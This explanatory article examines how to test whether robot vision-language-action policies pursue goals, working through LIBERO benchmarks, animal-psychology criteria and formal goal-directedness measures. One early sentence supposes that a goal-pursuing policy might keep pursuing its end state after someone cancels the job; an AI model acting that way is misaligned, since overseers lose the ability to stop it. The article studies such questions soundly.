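# Behavioral tests for goal-directedness in robot manipulation policies

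## Robot policies that follow instructions, and the question of whether they pursue goals

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Suppose someone tells a robot running such a policy to put a cup on a shelf. The arm grips the cup and lifts it, but halfway up the cup slips and falls back onto the table. The arm comes down, grips the cup again and puts it on the shelf.

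Most people watching would say that the robot was trying to get the cup onto the shelf. On this goal explanation, the policy pursues an end state, and it grasped the cup again because it had not yet reached that state. Two other explanations don't involve a goal. Every episode (one attempt at a task, from a set start to success or a time limit) begins with the policy seeing a cup standing on the table. On the fresh-start explanation, the policy sees the same thing after the drop, so it may just reach for the cup as it does at any start. On the copied-recovery explanation, perhaps a person who demonstrated the task for the training data also dropped the cup and picked it up, and the policy reproduces that part of the demonstration. A video of the scene fits all three explanations equally well.

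The second grasp helps the user whatever its cause, but the user needs the right explanation to predict whether the robot will try again when the cup rolls somewhere it never was in the demonstrations. A designer of bounded services, the kind of AI system that the researcher Eric Drexler proposes, has nearly the opposite concern, because a policy that pursues an end state might keep pursuing it after someone has cancelled the job.

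### From image to motion

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a system that requires both images and language as input and generates control commands directly. This definition excludes a language model that only picks from a set of ready-made skills. Google introduced the name in July 2023 for its RT-2 model, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*.

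One pass through such a policy has the same general form in most systems, and Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, write it down. The camera supplies an image, the user supplies the instruction, and sensors in the joints often add the current position of the arm. A visual encoder converts the image into tokens, the same kind of unit in which a language model handles text. Image tokens and instruction tokens then go together into the backbone, a vision-language model that has already learned from internet-scale collections of pictures and text. Finally an action head converts the backbone's internal state into motor commands: for a single arm, joint velocities or small displacements of the hand, plus a command to the gripper. In symbols,

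$$A_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell, q_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $q_t$ the joint positions, $\theta$ the weights of the network and $A_t$ the motions that come out.

The backbone lets these policies follow instructions about things that appear in no robot data. Understanding AI describes a demonstration in which Google's researchers put a can of Coca-Cola next to photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data.

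Action heads differ more. OpenVLA is an open-source policy from 2024 that many experiments use. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenVLA divides the range of each motion component into 256 bins and represents them with the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary, so the model can output a movement as it would output a word. π0, a policy that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024, instead starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a smooth movement, a method known as flow matching.

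Most recent policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of motions, and execute some or all of it before taking a new image. The policy in *MiniWAM* (2026), for example, predicts 16 motions and executes the first ten before it takes another image. At 20 motions a second, the default rate of its simulator, the robot moves for half a second without new visual input. If the cup slips during the third motion, the empty hand keeps moving upward for seven more. The next image shows the cup back on the table, and the policy predicts the next chunk from that image.

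These policies usually act only on their current inputs. In Sa and colleagues' formulation, each action chunk depends on the latest observation, the instruction and the joint positions, and no component plans the whole trajectory in advance. OpenVLA receives a single image per step. Such a policy has no record of having held the cup a second ago, so its second grasp can only be a response to how the scene looks after the drop. In that scene, the arm hangs over the table instead of resting in its starting pose, and the cup may lie on its side. The fresh-start explanation therefore holds only if the policy treats this image as close enough to an ordinary starting image.

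A policy without memory may still pursue a goal. It receives the instruction again with every chunk of actions, and a chess program that sees only the current position can still play to win. Every motion of a memoryless policy is a reaction to the present input, including the motions that a goal explanation would cite. The dispute is over whether those reactions get the cup onto the shelf from many situations and by various means, or only from situations that resemble the training data.

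Policies without memory have a characteristic failure, the repetition loop. If the picture after a failed grasp looks just like the picture before it, the policy may repeat the same motions and fail in the same way, over and over. Random noise in the action head can break the loop by varying the motions slightly. Evaluators sometimes fix the noise to make results reproducible. *MiniWAM* reuses one random seed every time the policy replans within a trial, so an identical input would produce an identical chunk.

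Some robots also have a second model that gives the policy instructions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a planning model, launched by Google in July 2026, that breaks up multi-step tasks and leaves motor execution to a VLA policy. On such a robot, the second grasp might happen because the planner issued "pick up the cup" again, in which case the retry is evidence about the planner. To draw conclusions about the VLA policy, researchers have to know which component produced the behavior.

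### Imitation learning and RL fine-tuning

VLA policies mostly learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times by remote control, and training adjusts the network until its output matches theirs. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lVert \pi_\theta(o,\ell) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

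Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations and $a$ is the motion the human made when given image $o$ and instruction $\ell$. The loss is the average squared distance between the human's motion and the policy's. It contains no term for whether the cup reached the shelf.

It also contains nothing about what happens when the policy acts on its own. A small error moves the arm slightly off any demonstrated path, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the errors build until the robot faces scenes that the training data never covered, which can include a dropped cup. With imitation alone, a good second grasp requires either an image that resembles something in the demonstrations or a demonstrator who showed the recovery.

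Some developers now deliberately add recoveries to their training data. The Chinese company Meituan trained its policy Meituan-Robotics-0 with a method named Rollback, which pairs behavior that a human operator overrode with the operator's corrections, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026). The policy gets examples of both what to avoid and what to do. If it picked up a dropped cup, the obvious first explanation to check would be that it was copying a recovery from its training data.

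Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning lets the policy act and adjusts it toward whatever earned reward. The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,\ell)\right]$$

The expectation is over episodes $\tau$ of length $M$ that the policy produces, $R(s_t,\ell)$ is the reward for being in state $s_t$ under instruction $\ell$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below one gives early reward more weight than late reward. If the policy drops the cup and then succeeds on a second grasp, the episode gets somewhat less reward than a clean one when $\gamma$ is below one, but more than an episode that ends with the cup on the table. The formula doesn't include human motion, so if the policy happens to succeed on a second grasp, training makes that behavior more likely, whether or not anyone demonstrated it.

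This makes RL fine-tuning the more natural place to look for goal pursuit, though the formula doesn't settle the matter. Reward strengthens whatever behavior preceded it, and a habit can earn reward as reliably as pursuit of the end state. A habit here is a response that the situation triggers whether or not its outcome is still available or wanted. Liu, Gao and colleagues also allow rewards for completing stages of a task, as well as for finishing it. If grasping is one of those stages, a policy could learn to grasp for that reward rather than as a step toward putting the object on the shelf. Their experiments start with OpenVLA, already trained on demonstrations, and warm it up with 140 more, so copied behavior may survive the RL fine-tuning.

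The literature describes policies in terms of goals, which can be misleading. Sa and colleagues write that a VLA policy learns to reach a goal state implied by the instruction, and they define an indicator that equals 1 when the final observation satisfies the instruction. But a human judge, a second model or a set of fixed rules computes that indicator. It is not part of the loss in imitation learning, though it can enter RL fine-tuning through the reward. The indicator is therefore part of the training or the test, and whether the trained network contains anything that plays the same role is an empirical question.

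### Policies in use in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA model. Meituan-Robotics-0 appeared the same week. Robbyant released the open-source LingBot-VLA 2.0 in July 2026 (The News International, *Robbyant unveils LingBot-VLA 2.0*, 2026). Physical Intelligence followed π0 with π0.5 in 2025 and, more recently, π0.7. The company says π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller hobby-grade arms (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

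Controlled experiments tend to use older policies than these, probably in part because the older ones are easier to access. Anyone can download π0 and π0.5 from GitHub, while Physical Intelligence offers its newest models through a hosted service, where customers upload data and get back a fine-tuned model they can query (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 13 October 2026). Findings about OpenVLA or π0.5 may not carry over to the policies now going into workplaces.

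### LIBERO, the benchmark behind most of the tests

Most of the simulation experiments build on *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally designed to study how robots keep old skills while learning new ones. It has 130 tasks for a simulated arm, with 50 human demonstrations for each. The scene with the cup would fit easily among these tasks. One existing instruction, which *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses as an example, is to pick up the book on the left and place it on top of the shelf.

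The tasks come in suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls and the instruction specifies one by its location. In LIBERO-Object, the object to pick up changes from task to task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and changes only what the robot should do with them, so the policy cannot identify its task from the image alone. The remaining 100 tasks mix these demands; 90 are short (LIBERO-90) and ten are long (LIBERO-10, also known as LIBERO-Long). Evaluations of VLA policies commonly report results on Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, 40 tasks in total.

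A LIBERO task is formally defined by a distribution of initial states and a success predicate, which is the rule for whether a state counts as completing the task. Each task comes with 50 saved initial states for evaluation, which differ slightly in where objects are placed. The predicate is a list of conditions that must all hold at once. For the cup, it might be On(cup, shelf). For the LIBERO-10 task of putting a bowl in the bottom drawer and closing it, *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives two conditions, that the bowl is inside the drawer and that the drawer is closed.

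The predicate depends only on the state of the scene, not on how the robot reached it. An episode in which the robot drops the cup and recovers scores the same as one smooth movement, so a published success rate of 95 percent may include many retries or none. The simulation also stops as soon as the predicate comes true, so a standard episode never shows what the arm would do after finishing its task. To study persistence, experimenters have to change the scene or record more than the final score. The selection of episodes can also matter. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* excludes runs in which the robot stands still for all 400 steps, treating them as artifacts. That may be reasonable for measuring skill, but a policy can also freeze after a failure.

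Time limits also vary between papers. *RoboThink* (2026), which pairs a VLA policy with a reasoning agent, lists what it calls LIBERO's standard limits, but *ELMO* (2026) uses a different limit on one suite. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI models as robot controllers, allows the most time.

| Paper | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboThink*, standard limits | 220 | 280 | 300 | not given |
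| *ELMO* | 280 | 280 | 300 | 520 |
| *MiniWAM* | 400 | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| *From Reasoning to Action* | not tested | not tested | not tested | 900 |

*Maximum number of control steps per episode.*

At 20 steps a second, a 220-step limit gives the robot 11 seconds and a 400-step limit gives it 20. A robot that drops its object after eight seconds has three seconds left for another attempt under the shorter limit and twelve under the longer one. The same policy making the same second grasp could therefore count as a failure in one paper and a recovery in another.

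## What philosophers and animal psychologists count as pursuing a goal

A longer time limit increases the number of recoveries recorded, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the robot was trying to put the cup on the shelf. Philosophers and psychologists faced the same problem with torpedoes, bacteria and rats, and proposed several criteria that an observer can apply without knowing how the system works.

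### Steering by feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

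Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague in their definition of purposeful behavior, and they singled out a narrower class controlled by negative feedback. In this class, the gap between the object's present state and the final one steers the object, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot it. A snake striking at a frog falls outside this class because the strike is over before a signal from the snake's eye could change it.

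By this standard, an action chunk resembles a strike, because the policy can correct its course only between chunks. The policy does use feedback over a whole episode, but so would any policy that looks at the scene again after dropping the cup. The new image guides the second grasp whether the policy is pursuing a goal, starting afresh, or copying a recovery from its demonstrations. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to find out in what range of situations the correction works.

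### Persistence and plasticity

In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), the psychologist Edward Tolman treated purpose as something observable. He looked for an animal that keeps trying until it reaches some end and learns to choose the more efficient ways of getting there. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) reports a later example from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff, in which a rat that has learned to run through a maze swims to the food after someone floods the maze. The rat could not have done this by repeating a fixed sequence of running movements.

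According to Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Richard Braithwaite (1953) proposed that the distinguishing mark of goal-directedness is plasticity, or movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel (1977) also required persistence. In the summary of Nagel's view in Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), a plastic system can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points, and a persistent system stays on course despite disturbances by making internal adjustments. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 percent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and both rates change when the water content rises or falls.

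Persistence means that the robot tries again to put the cup on the shelf after the cup slips. Plasticity means that it also gets the cup there from the far corner of the table or with a different grip. A robot stuck in a repetition loop has persistence without plasticity.

Lee and McShea turned both properties into numbers. They divide a path into moves and calculate persistence as

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

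where $G$ is the number of moves toward the goal, $N$ the number of all moves, and $R$ the probability that a randomly moving object would make a move toward the goal in the same surroundings. Random movement gives an expected value of 0 and a path without a single wrong move gives 1. The correction $R$ matters because the surroundings can do the steering. A bacterium at the edge of a dish tends to move toward the center simply because it has few other places to go. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path against the starting distance and take

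$$Q = \frac{1}{S}$$

where $S$ is the slope of the best-fitting line. If every extra centimeter of distance adds exactly one centimeter of path, $Q$ is 1.

Persistence in this sense doesn't require memory. Lee and McShea note that it amounts to a tendency to move toward the goal from any point, however the object got there. A VLA policy with no record of having held the cup could therefore get a perfect score.

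Lee and McShea's two demonstrations show that a system can score high on one property and low on the other. *E. coli* bacteria swimming toward a chemical attractant had a persistence of only about 0.04 along most of the channel, but a plasticity of 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the finish line was. A person searching for a hidden heat source with one fingertip on a metal plate scored between 0.08 and 0.47 for persistence at moderate distances, and 0.18 for plasticity. The two setups have almost nothing in common, so these scores don't show that people are more persistent and less plastic than bacteria, and Lee and McShea warn against the comparison. The same caution applies to comparing scores for two robots tested on different tables with different time limits.

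The experimenter also has to specify the goal and its location beforehand, and the formulas set no threshold for $P$ or $Q$ at which goal pursuit begins. A robot that first moves away from the cup to get around a box gets a lower persistence score, although many people would take the detour as a sign that it has a goal.

Another criterion is when the activity stops, which a success rate doesn't measure. Russell, in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged chapter from a 1945 book, lists among the marks of goal-directed activity that it ends when it reaches the goal and otherwise usually continues. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also allow for "coherent abandonment". Someone who gives up on putting a cup on a shelf because the cup broke may still have had that goal, so more persistence isn't always better evidence of a goal.

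### Outcome devaluation

A rat that presses a lever that delivers food may be doing so to get the food, or out of habit when it sees the lever. Persistence doesn't distinguish the two, because a strong habit is also persistent.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated them by making the food unwanted. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. One experiment presented the two foods on separate days, and another alternated them within each session. The researchers then used illness after eating to give the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything, and the experimental group pressed less than the control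 group.

The lever delivered no food during this test, because rats that pressed it and tasted the food they now disliked could have learned on the spot to stop. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad. Illness in general can't explain the difference, because the control rats had also acquired an aversion. Adams and Dickinson confirmed in a later test that the two aversions were about equally strong.

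If pressing had been only a habit, the groups should have pressed equally often. The difference doesn't show that every press was goal-directed, and training affects how much of the pressing is habitual. In later experiments, devaluing the food tended to reduce pressing more when food had come in proportion to the number of presses than when pressing faster had brought the rat little extra food.

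Okasha reports that Dickinson later required a goal-directed action to be sensitive both to whether the animal currently wants the outcome and to whether the action still causes it. Okasha finds the causal requirement too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to learn a new link between action and reward.

A robot has no appetite to spoil, so an experimenter would have to change by training which results the policy brings about. Suppose a policy has learned to open a drawer and fetch the cup inside, and also to fetch a bowl that stands in the open. A devaluation experiment could then look like this:

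| Rats | Robot |
|---|---|
| Press a lever for one food, get another food free | Open a drawer to fetch a cup, fetch a bowl from the open table |
| Experimental group: aversion to the earned food | Train one copy of the policy to leave the cup alone, with the cup in view and no drawer in the scene |
| Control group: aversion to the free food | Train another copy to leave the bowl alone, also without the drawer |
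| Return the lever, but deliver no food | Show both copies the closed, empty drawer, without further training |
| Check that the aversions are equally strong | Check that each copy avoids its own object equally reliably |

If the copy that avoids the cup now opens the drawer less often than the copy that avoids the bowl, then opening the drawer depended on what it led to. The test instruction has to be something like "fetch what is in the drawer", because a policy given the word "cup" might just have learned to stop at that word. A policy trained by behavioral cloning could well keep opening the drawer, since it can match a demonstrator's motions without connecting the drawer with the cup.

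Giving the robot a new instruction is much easier. But the policy may have learned a separate response to each instruction, so a change in behavior wouldn't show that the robot had opened the drawer for the sake of the cup.

### Marbles, missing objects and rival goals

A marble in a bowl passes both of Nagel's tests, because it returns to the bottom after a push and can get there from any side. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau reviews attempts to exclude such cases. Nagel added the requirement that the variables governing the system be independent. A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with temperature meets this requirement, because gravity and temperature vary independently, but it isn't goal-directed. Requiring two independent restoring forces instead would still admit a steel pendulum above a magnet. Nagel's last version requires the system's own structure to bring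 about the balance between disturbance and correction. The marble then qualifies again, because the balance disappears if the bowl shatters. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition is sufficient.

Tugby (2024) considers even thermostats arguably goal-directed. A robot experiment doesn't need to settle which systems count as goal-directed, as long as it measures the range of conditions under which the system reaches the end state. A marble reaches the bottom of a slope only if the whole path is downhill, so the first ridge stops it. William James used obstacles of this kind to distinguish fixed ends from fixed means. A policy that recovers when the cup moves by a hand's width but not when it moves across the table also has a range, and knowing that range is more useful than knowing whether the policy counts as goal-directed.

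Israel Scheffler (1959) raised a problem for feedback accounts of goal pursuit. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but an object that doesn't exist can't send back signals to correct the search. Okasha adds the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. His preferred reply is to look for an internal state that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior. This lets the salmon count as pursuing a goal, but it leaves the observer without a simple test. Several robot experiments have recorded reaching for an absent object. If a robot's hand closes where a cup used to be, the reach is consistent with the policy acting on an internal representation of the cup, but also with it repeating a familiar motion that no longer depends on any cup.

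One behavior can also fit several goals. A robot that always puts the same cup on the same shelf may be pursuing a cup on the shelf, any object on the shelf, or a clear table. Okasha thinks behavior underdetermines the goal so heavily that philosophers should give up on purely behavioral definitions. This is a good reason not to expect a single experiment to identify the goal, but experiments can still rule out candidates. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Daylight and other conditions in the water vary together, so watching the plankton in a lake doesn't show which of them the plankton respond to. An experimenter can use artificial lamps to change the light alone. Okasha corrects some of Wright's biology but agrees that light is the main cue. An experimenter can similarly separate an object from its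 usual place in a robot test by putting the cup where the bowl usually stands.

### The argument that no measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticize a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that one can predict its behavior well by assuming it optimizes for that outcome. The standard example is a mouse in a grid with a piece of cheese.

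Rajcic and Søgaard vary the mouse-and-cheese illustration to show where it fails. Without any cheese, no path is better than another, so aimless wandering looks the same as the best possible search. If a stone replaces the mouse, it can't move, so its behavior can't count for or against a craving for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up inside whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect partly answers these objections. But Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse "affects" its fall into the black hole depends on how the modeler sets up the problem.

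They also ask whether a mouse's goal should be described as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. With two mice, the best move for each can depend on what it expects the other to do, which makes the calculation grow exponentially. They conclude that a score measures the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, not an underlying property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard's one experiment looks inside networks rather than at their behavior. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside networks in general, because the earlier study they criticize used the networks' activations, not their weights. They also acknowledge that the classifier's limits might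 explain the result.

Suppose their conclusion is right, and an experimenter runs a hypothetical test of two robot policies. The experimenter specifies the outcome as On(cup, shelf), moves the cup 20 centimeters during each episode, and gives each policy 100 attempts. Policy A succeeds 80 times and policy B succeeds 10 times. Although the experimenter chose how to describe the outcome, they did not choose the counts, and a colleague who rejects all talk of goals would count the same successes.

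The ranking might reverse if the outcome is described as "some object on the shelf", because policy B could score higher by grabbing whatever now stands in the cup's old position. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that no ranking holds under every description. But the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that policy A follows the cup and policy B goes to a particular place, which a user would want to know before moving the furniture. In a related argument against the view that goals depend on human interest, Bedau points out that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't make the marble goal-directed.

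Rajcic and Søgaard concede much of this. They don't consider the measures misguided, but they want researchers to state their assumptions. They also recommend simulations where features such as persistence can be observed without attributing mental states. Their objection applies most strongly if researchers, tempted by a good result, go from "this policy recovers the cup under these conditions" to "this policy has a goal" with no conditions attached.

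### What a test has to vary and hold fixed

The examples of the stone and the black hole show that a robot test must allow the policy both to succeed and to fail. Before moving the cup during an episode, an experimenter should start some episodes with the cup already at the new position. If the robot can't pick it up there either, its failure after the move reflects poor skill and isn't evidence about persistence. Conversely, if the cup sat in a tray whose sloping sides returned it to its starting point after every drop, almost any policy would look persistent.

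Within those limits, the experimenter should vary the cup's position, the available routes and the value of the outcome, preferably one at a time. The experimenter should also separate the goal from whatever usually accompanies it, for example by moving the object from its usual place. Some of the changes should lie outside the training data, because otherwise the policy may just be copying a recovery it was trained on. A comparison condition also helps, as it did with the rats. Moving an irrelevant bowl, for example, changes the image but not the task, so it shows how much a change in the image alone disturbs the policy.

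The weights, success predicate and time limit should stay the same throughout, and so should the instruction unless it is being tested. Recording should continue after a standard LIBERO episode would stop, to show whether the arm leaves the cup on the shelf.

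## Formal measures of goal-directedness, worked on a pick-and-place task

A test that moves or removes the cup produces a record of what the policy did in each situation. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn such a record into a number, and three are simple enough to calculate by hand for the dropped cup. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such number is objective, and the calculations show where the experimenter's choices affect the result.

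### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) formalizes this idea as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better a noisy optimizer of a candidate utility function predicts a policy's actions than uniform guessing does.

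To calculate it, the experimenter first chooses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 if the cup ends up on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The next step is to model a system that optimizes this utility with some level of skill. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so the model assumes nothing beyond that level of success. For a single decision, this noisy optimizer chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

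$$p_\beta(d\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta u(d',s)}}$$

where $u(d,s)$ is the expected utility of the option and $\beta$ sets the skill. At $\beta = 0$ the optimizer picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. The experimenter then finds the $\beta$ that best predicts what the policy $\pi$ actually did. With $n$ options,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln p_\beta(d\mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

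The score is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If a policy makes several decisions, their contributions add up. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that can go left or right heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time and scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

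Now take the robot, with invented numbers as an illustration. The cup has slipped, and the policy can either retry or carry on, which means moving its empty hand to the shelf and coming to rest there. Retrying has the higher utility, and the policy retries in 90 percent of trials. The best-fitting optimizer then also retries 90 percent of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is

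$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.325$$

Uniform guessing gives −ln 2, or −0.693. The difference, ln 2 − 0.325, is about 0.37 nats.

The size of the benefit from retrying does not affect the score here, because if the experimenter halves the utility of success, doubling $\beta$ gives the same predictions. As long as retrying is always the better option, the score depends only on how consistently the policy chooses. A policy that reaches again after every slip purely out of habit would therefore get the full 0.69.

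The experimenter can expose this habit by making the cup disappear in half the trials, so that carrying on is the better option there. Suppose that the better option is worth 1 and the other 0 in both kinds of trial. The noisy optimizer then picks the better option with the same probability $p$ in both. A policy that always retries picks the better option in half the trials, so the average logarithm is

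$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the optimizer chooses at random and MEG is 0. MEG for the policy from the first example also drops from 0.37 to 0 if the policy retries 90 percent of the time whether or not there is a cup. A policy that retries when the cup is there and moves on when it is gone has a MEG of 0.69.

The score of exactly 0 depends on equal stakes. If stopping in a trial without a cup is worth only 0.2, because it saves only a little time, the policy that always retries scores about 0.17. If the utility is just LIBERO's success predicate, On(cup, shelf), retrying and stopping both have zero utility once the cup is gone, so the policy that always retries and the policy that stops when the cup is gone both score 0.35. To distinguish them, the experimenter needs a utility that penalizes retrying when the cup is gone.

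MEG also gives high scores to policies that reliably do the wrong thing. A policy that retries in only 10 percent of the trials in which retrying is the better choice also scores 0.37, because a negative $\beta$ predicts it just as accurately. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when the policy does worse than random, but they leave this out for simplicity.

Including the sign matters for VLA policies. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instructed several policies to pick up a visible object other than the one the scene usually calls for, and all of them mostly went for the usual object. If a policy did so in 90 percent of trials with two objects to choose from, its unsigned score for the goal "take the object named in the instruction" would be 0.37, the same as for a policy that obeyed 90 percent of the time. With the sign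 included, the first policy would score −0.37 for following the instruction and +0.37 for taking the usual object.

Instead of specifying one utility in advance, the experimenter can compute MEG as the highest score over all utilities that depend on a chosen set of variables, such as the final positions of the objects. For a policy that follows instructions, MacDermott and colleagues point out that the set should include the instruction. For example, a robot might fetch the cup when told to fetch the cup and the bowl when told to fetch the bowl, with each instruction given equally often. If the set contains only the object fetched, MEG is 0, because no fixed preference between cup and bowl predicts the robot's choices better than chance. Adding the instruction to the set raises MEG to 0.69.

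The score is uninformative for some choices of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For a robot, the variables should therefore describe the scene rather than the arm's movements.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and calculated an optimal policy's MEG score at each size. The score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. They interpreted the general decline as a sign that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, since more policies would succeed. Likewise, placing a cup on a shelf is weaker evidence of a goal if the cup starts right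 next to the shelf.

When a neural network instead searched for the utility that best fitted the policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the official one. Likewise, if a robot puts every cup on the same spot at the left end of the shelf, the goal "cup at the left end" will probably score higher than "cup on the shelf".

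### Performance relative to capability

If a robot's cup ends up on the table, the policy may have given up, or it may have tried again and missed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, don't separate the pursuit of a goal from the ability to reach it. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

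$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the return, or total reward, that the policy earns, $R_0$ is what random actions earn, and $R_c^*$ is what the best policy with the same capabilities $c$ would earn. The score is 0 for random performance and 1 for full use of the capabilities. A score above 1 means the experimenter has misjudged the capabilities.

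As a second illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a policy succeeds in 70 percent of its grasps and has time for three attempts. Random motion never gets the cup onto the shelf, and a grasped cup always arrives there. If attempts are independent, full use of the capability means that the policy fails only when it misses three times in a row, so it should succeed in

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$$

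or 97.3 percent of episodes. If it actually succeeds in 75 percent, it scores 0.75/0.973, or about 0.77.

A policy that never retried would succeed in 70 percent of episodes and still score 0.72, so most of the score comes from the first grasp. One would expect a 75 percent success rate from a policy that retries after only 22 percent of its failures. An experimenter who cares about retrying might therefore replace the random baseline with the success rate of a single attempt, which gives (0.75 − 0.70)/(0.973 − 0.70), or about 0.18. This departs from Everitt and colleagues' definition, but it measures how much of the possible benefit the policy gets from retrying.

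The score also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent, which later experiments on retrying give reason to doubt. After a miss, the cup may have rolled into an awkward position. If second and third grasps succeed only 30 percent of the time, full use yields a success rate of 85.3 percent and the same policy scores 0.88. The experimenter therefore has to measure grasping ability in the situations that follow a failure, for example by starting episodes with the cup on its side and the arm hanging over the table.

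Everitt and colleagues estimated capabilities from subtasks. In one task, a language model had to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. A separate subtask tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block. A simulation then used the errors from that subtask to choose two blocks 10,000 times, which predicted how tall the towers would be if the model measured equally well in the full task.

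Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of the prediction. The models measured each block less often when the measurement was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. In one task, each action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced with a random one. These two models still scored very high on it, although neither solved it perfectly.

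Their experiment most relevant to the dropped cup asked the model to stack 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a preset height, and the model could rebuild it or stop. The models' tendency to rebuild largely matched their ranking on the main measure, except among the Gemini models. But a tendency to continue is ambiguous evidence. When Everitt and colleagues counted how many measurements a model took before it settled on a height, some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, so a high count did not always reflect careful measuring. A robot stuck in a repetition loop would also get a high count of attempts.

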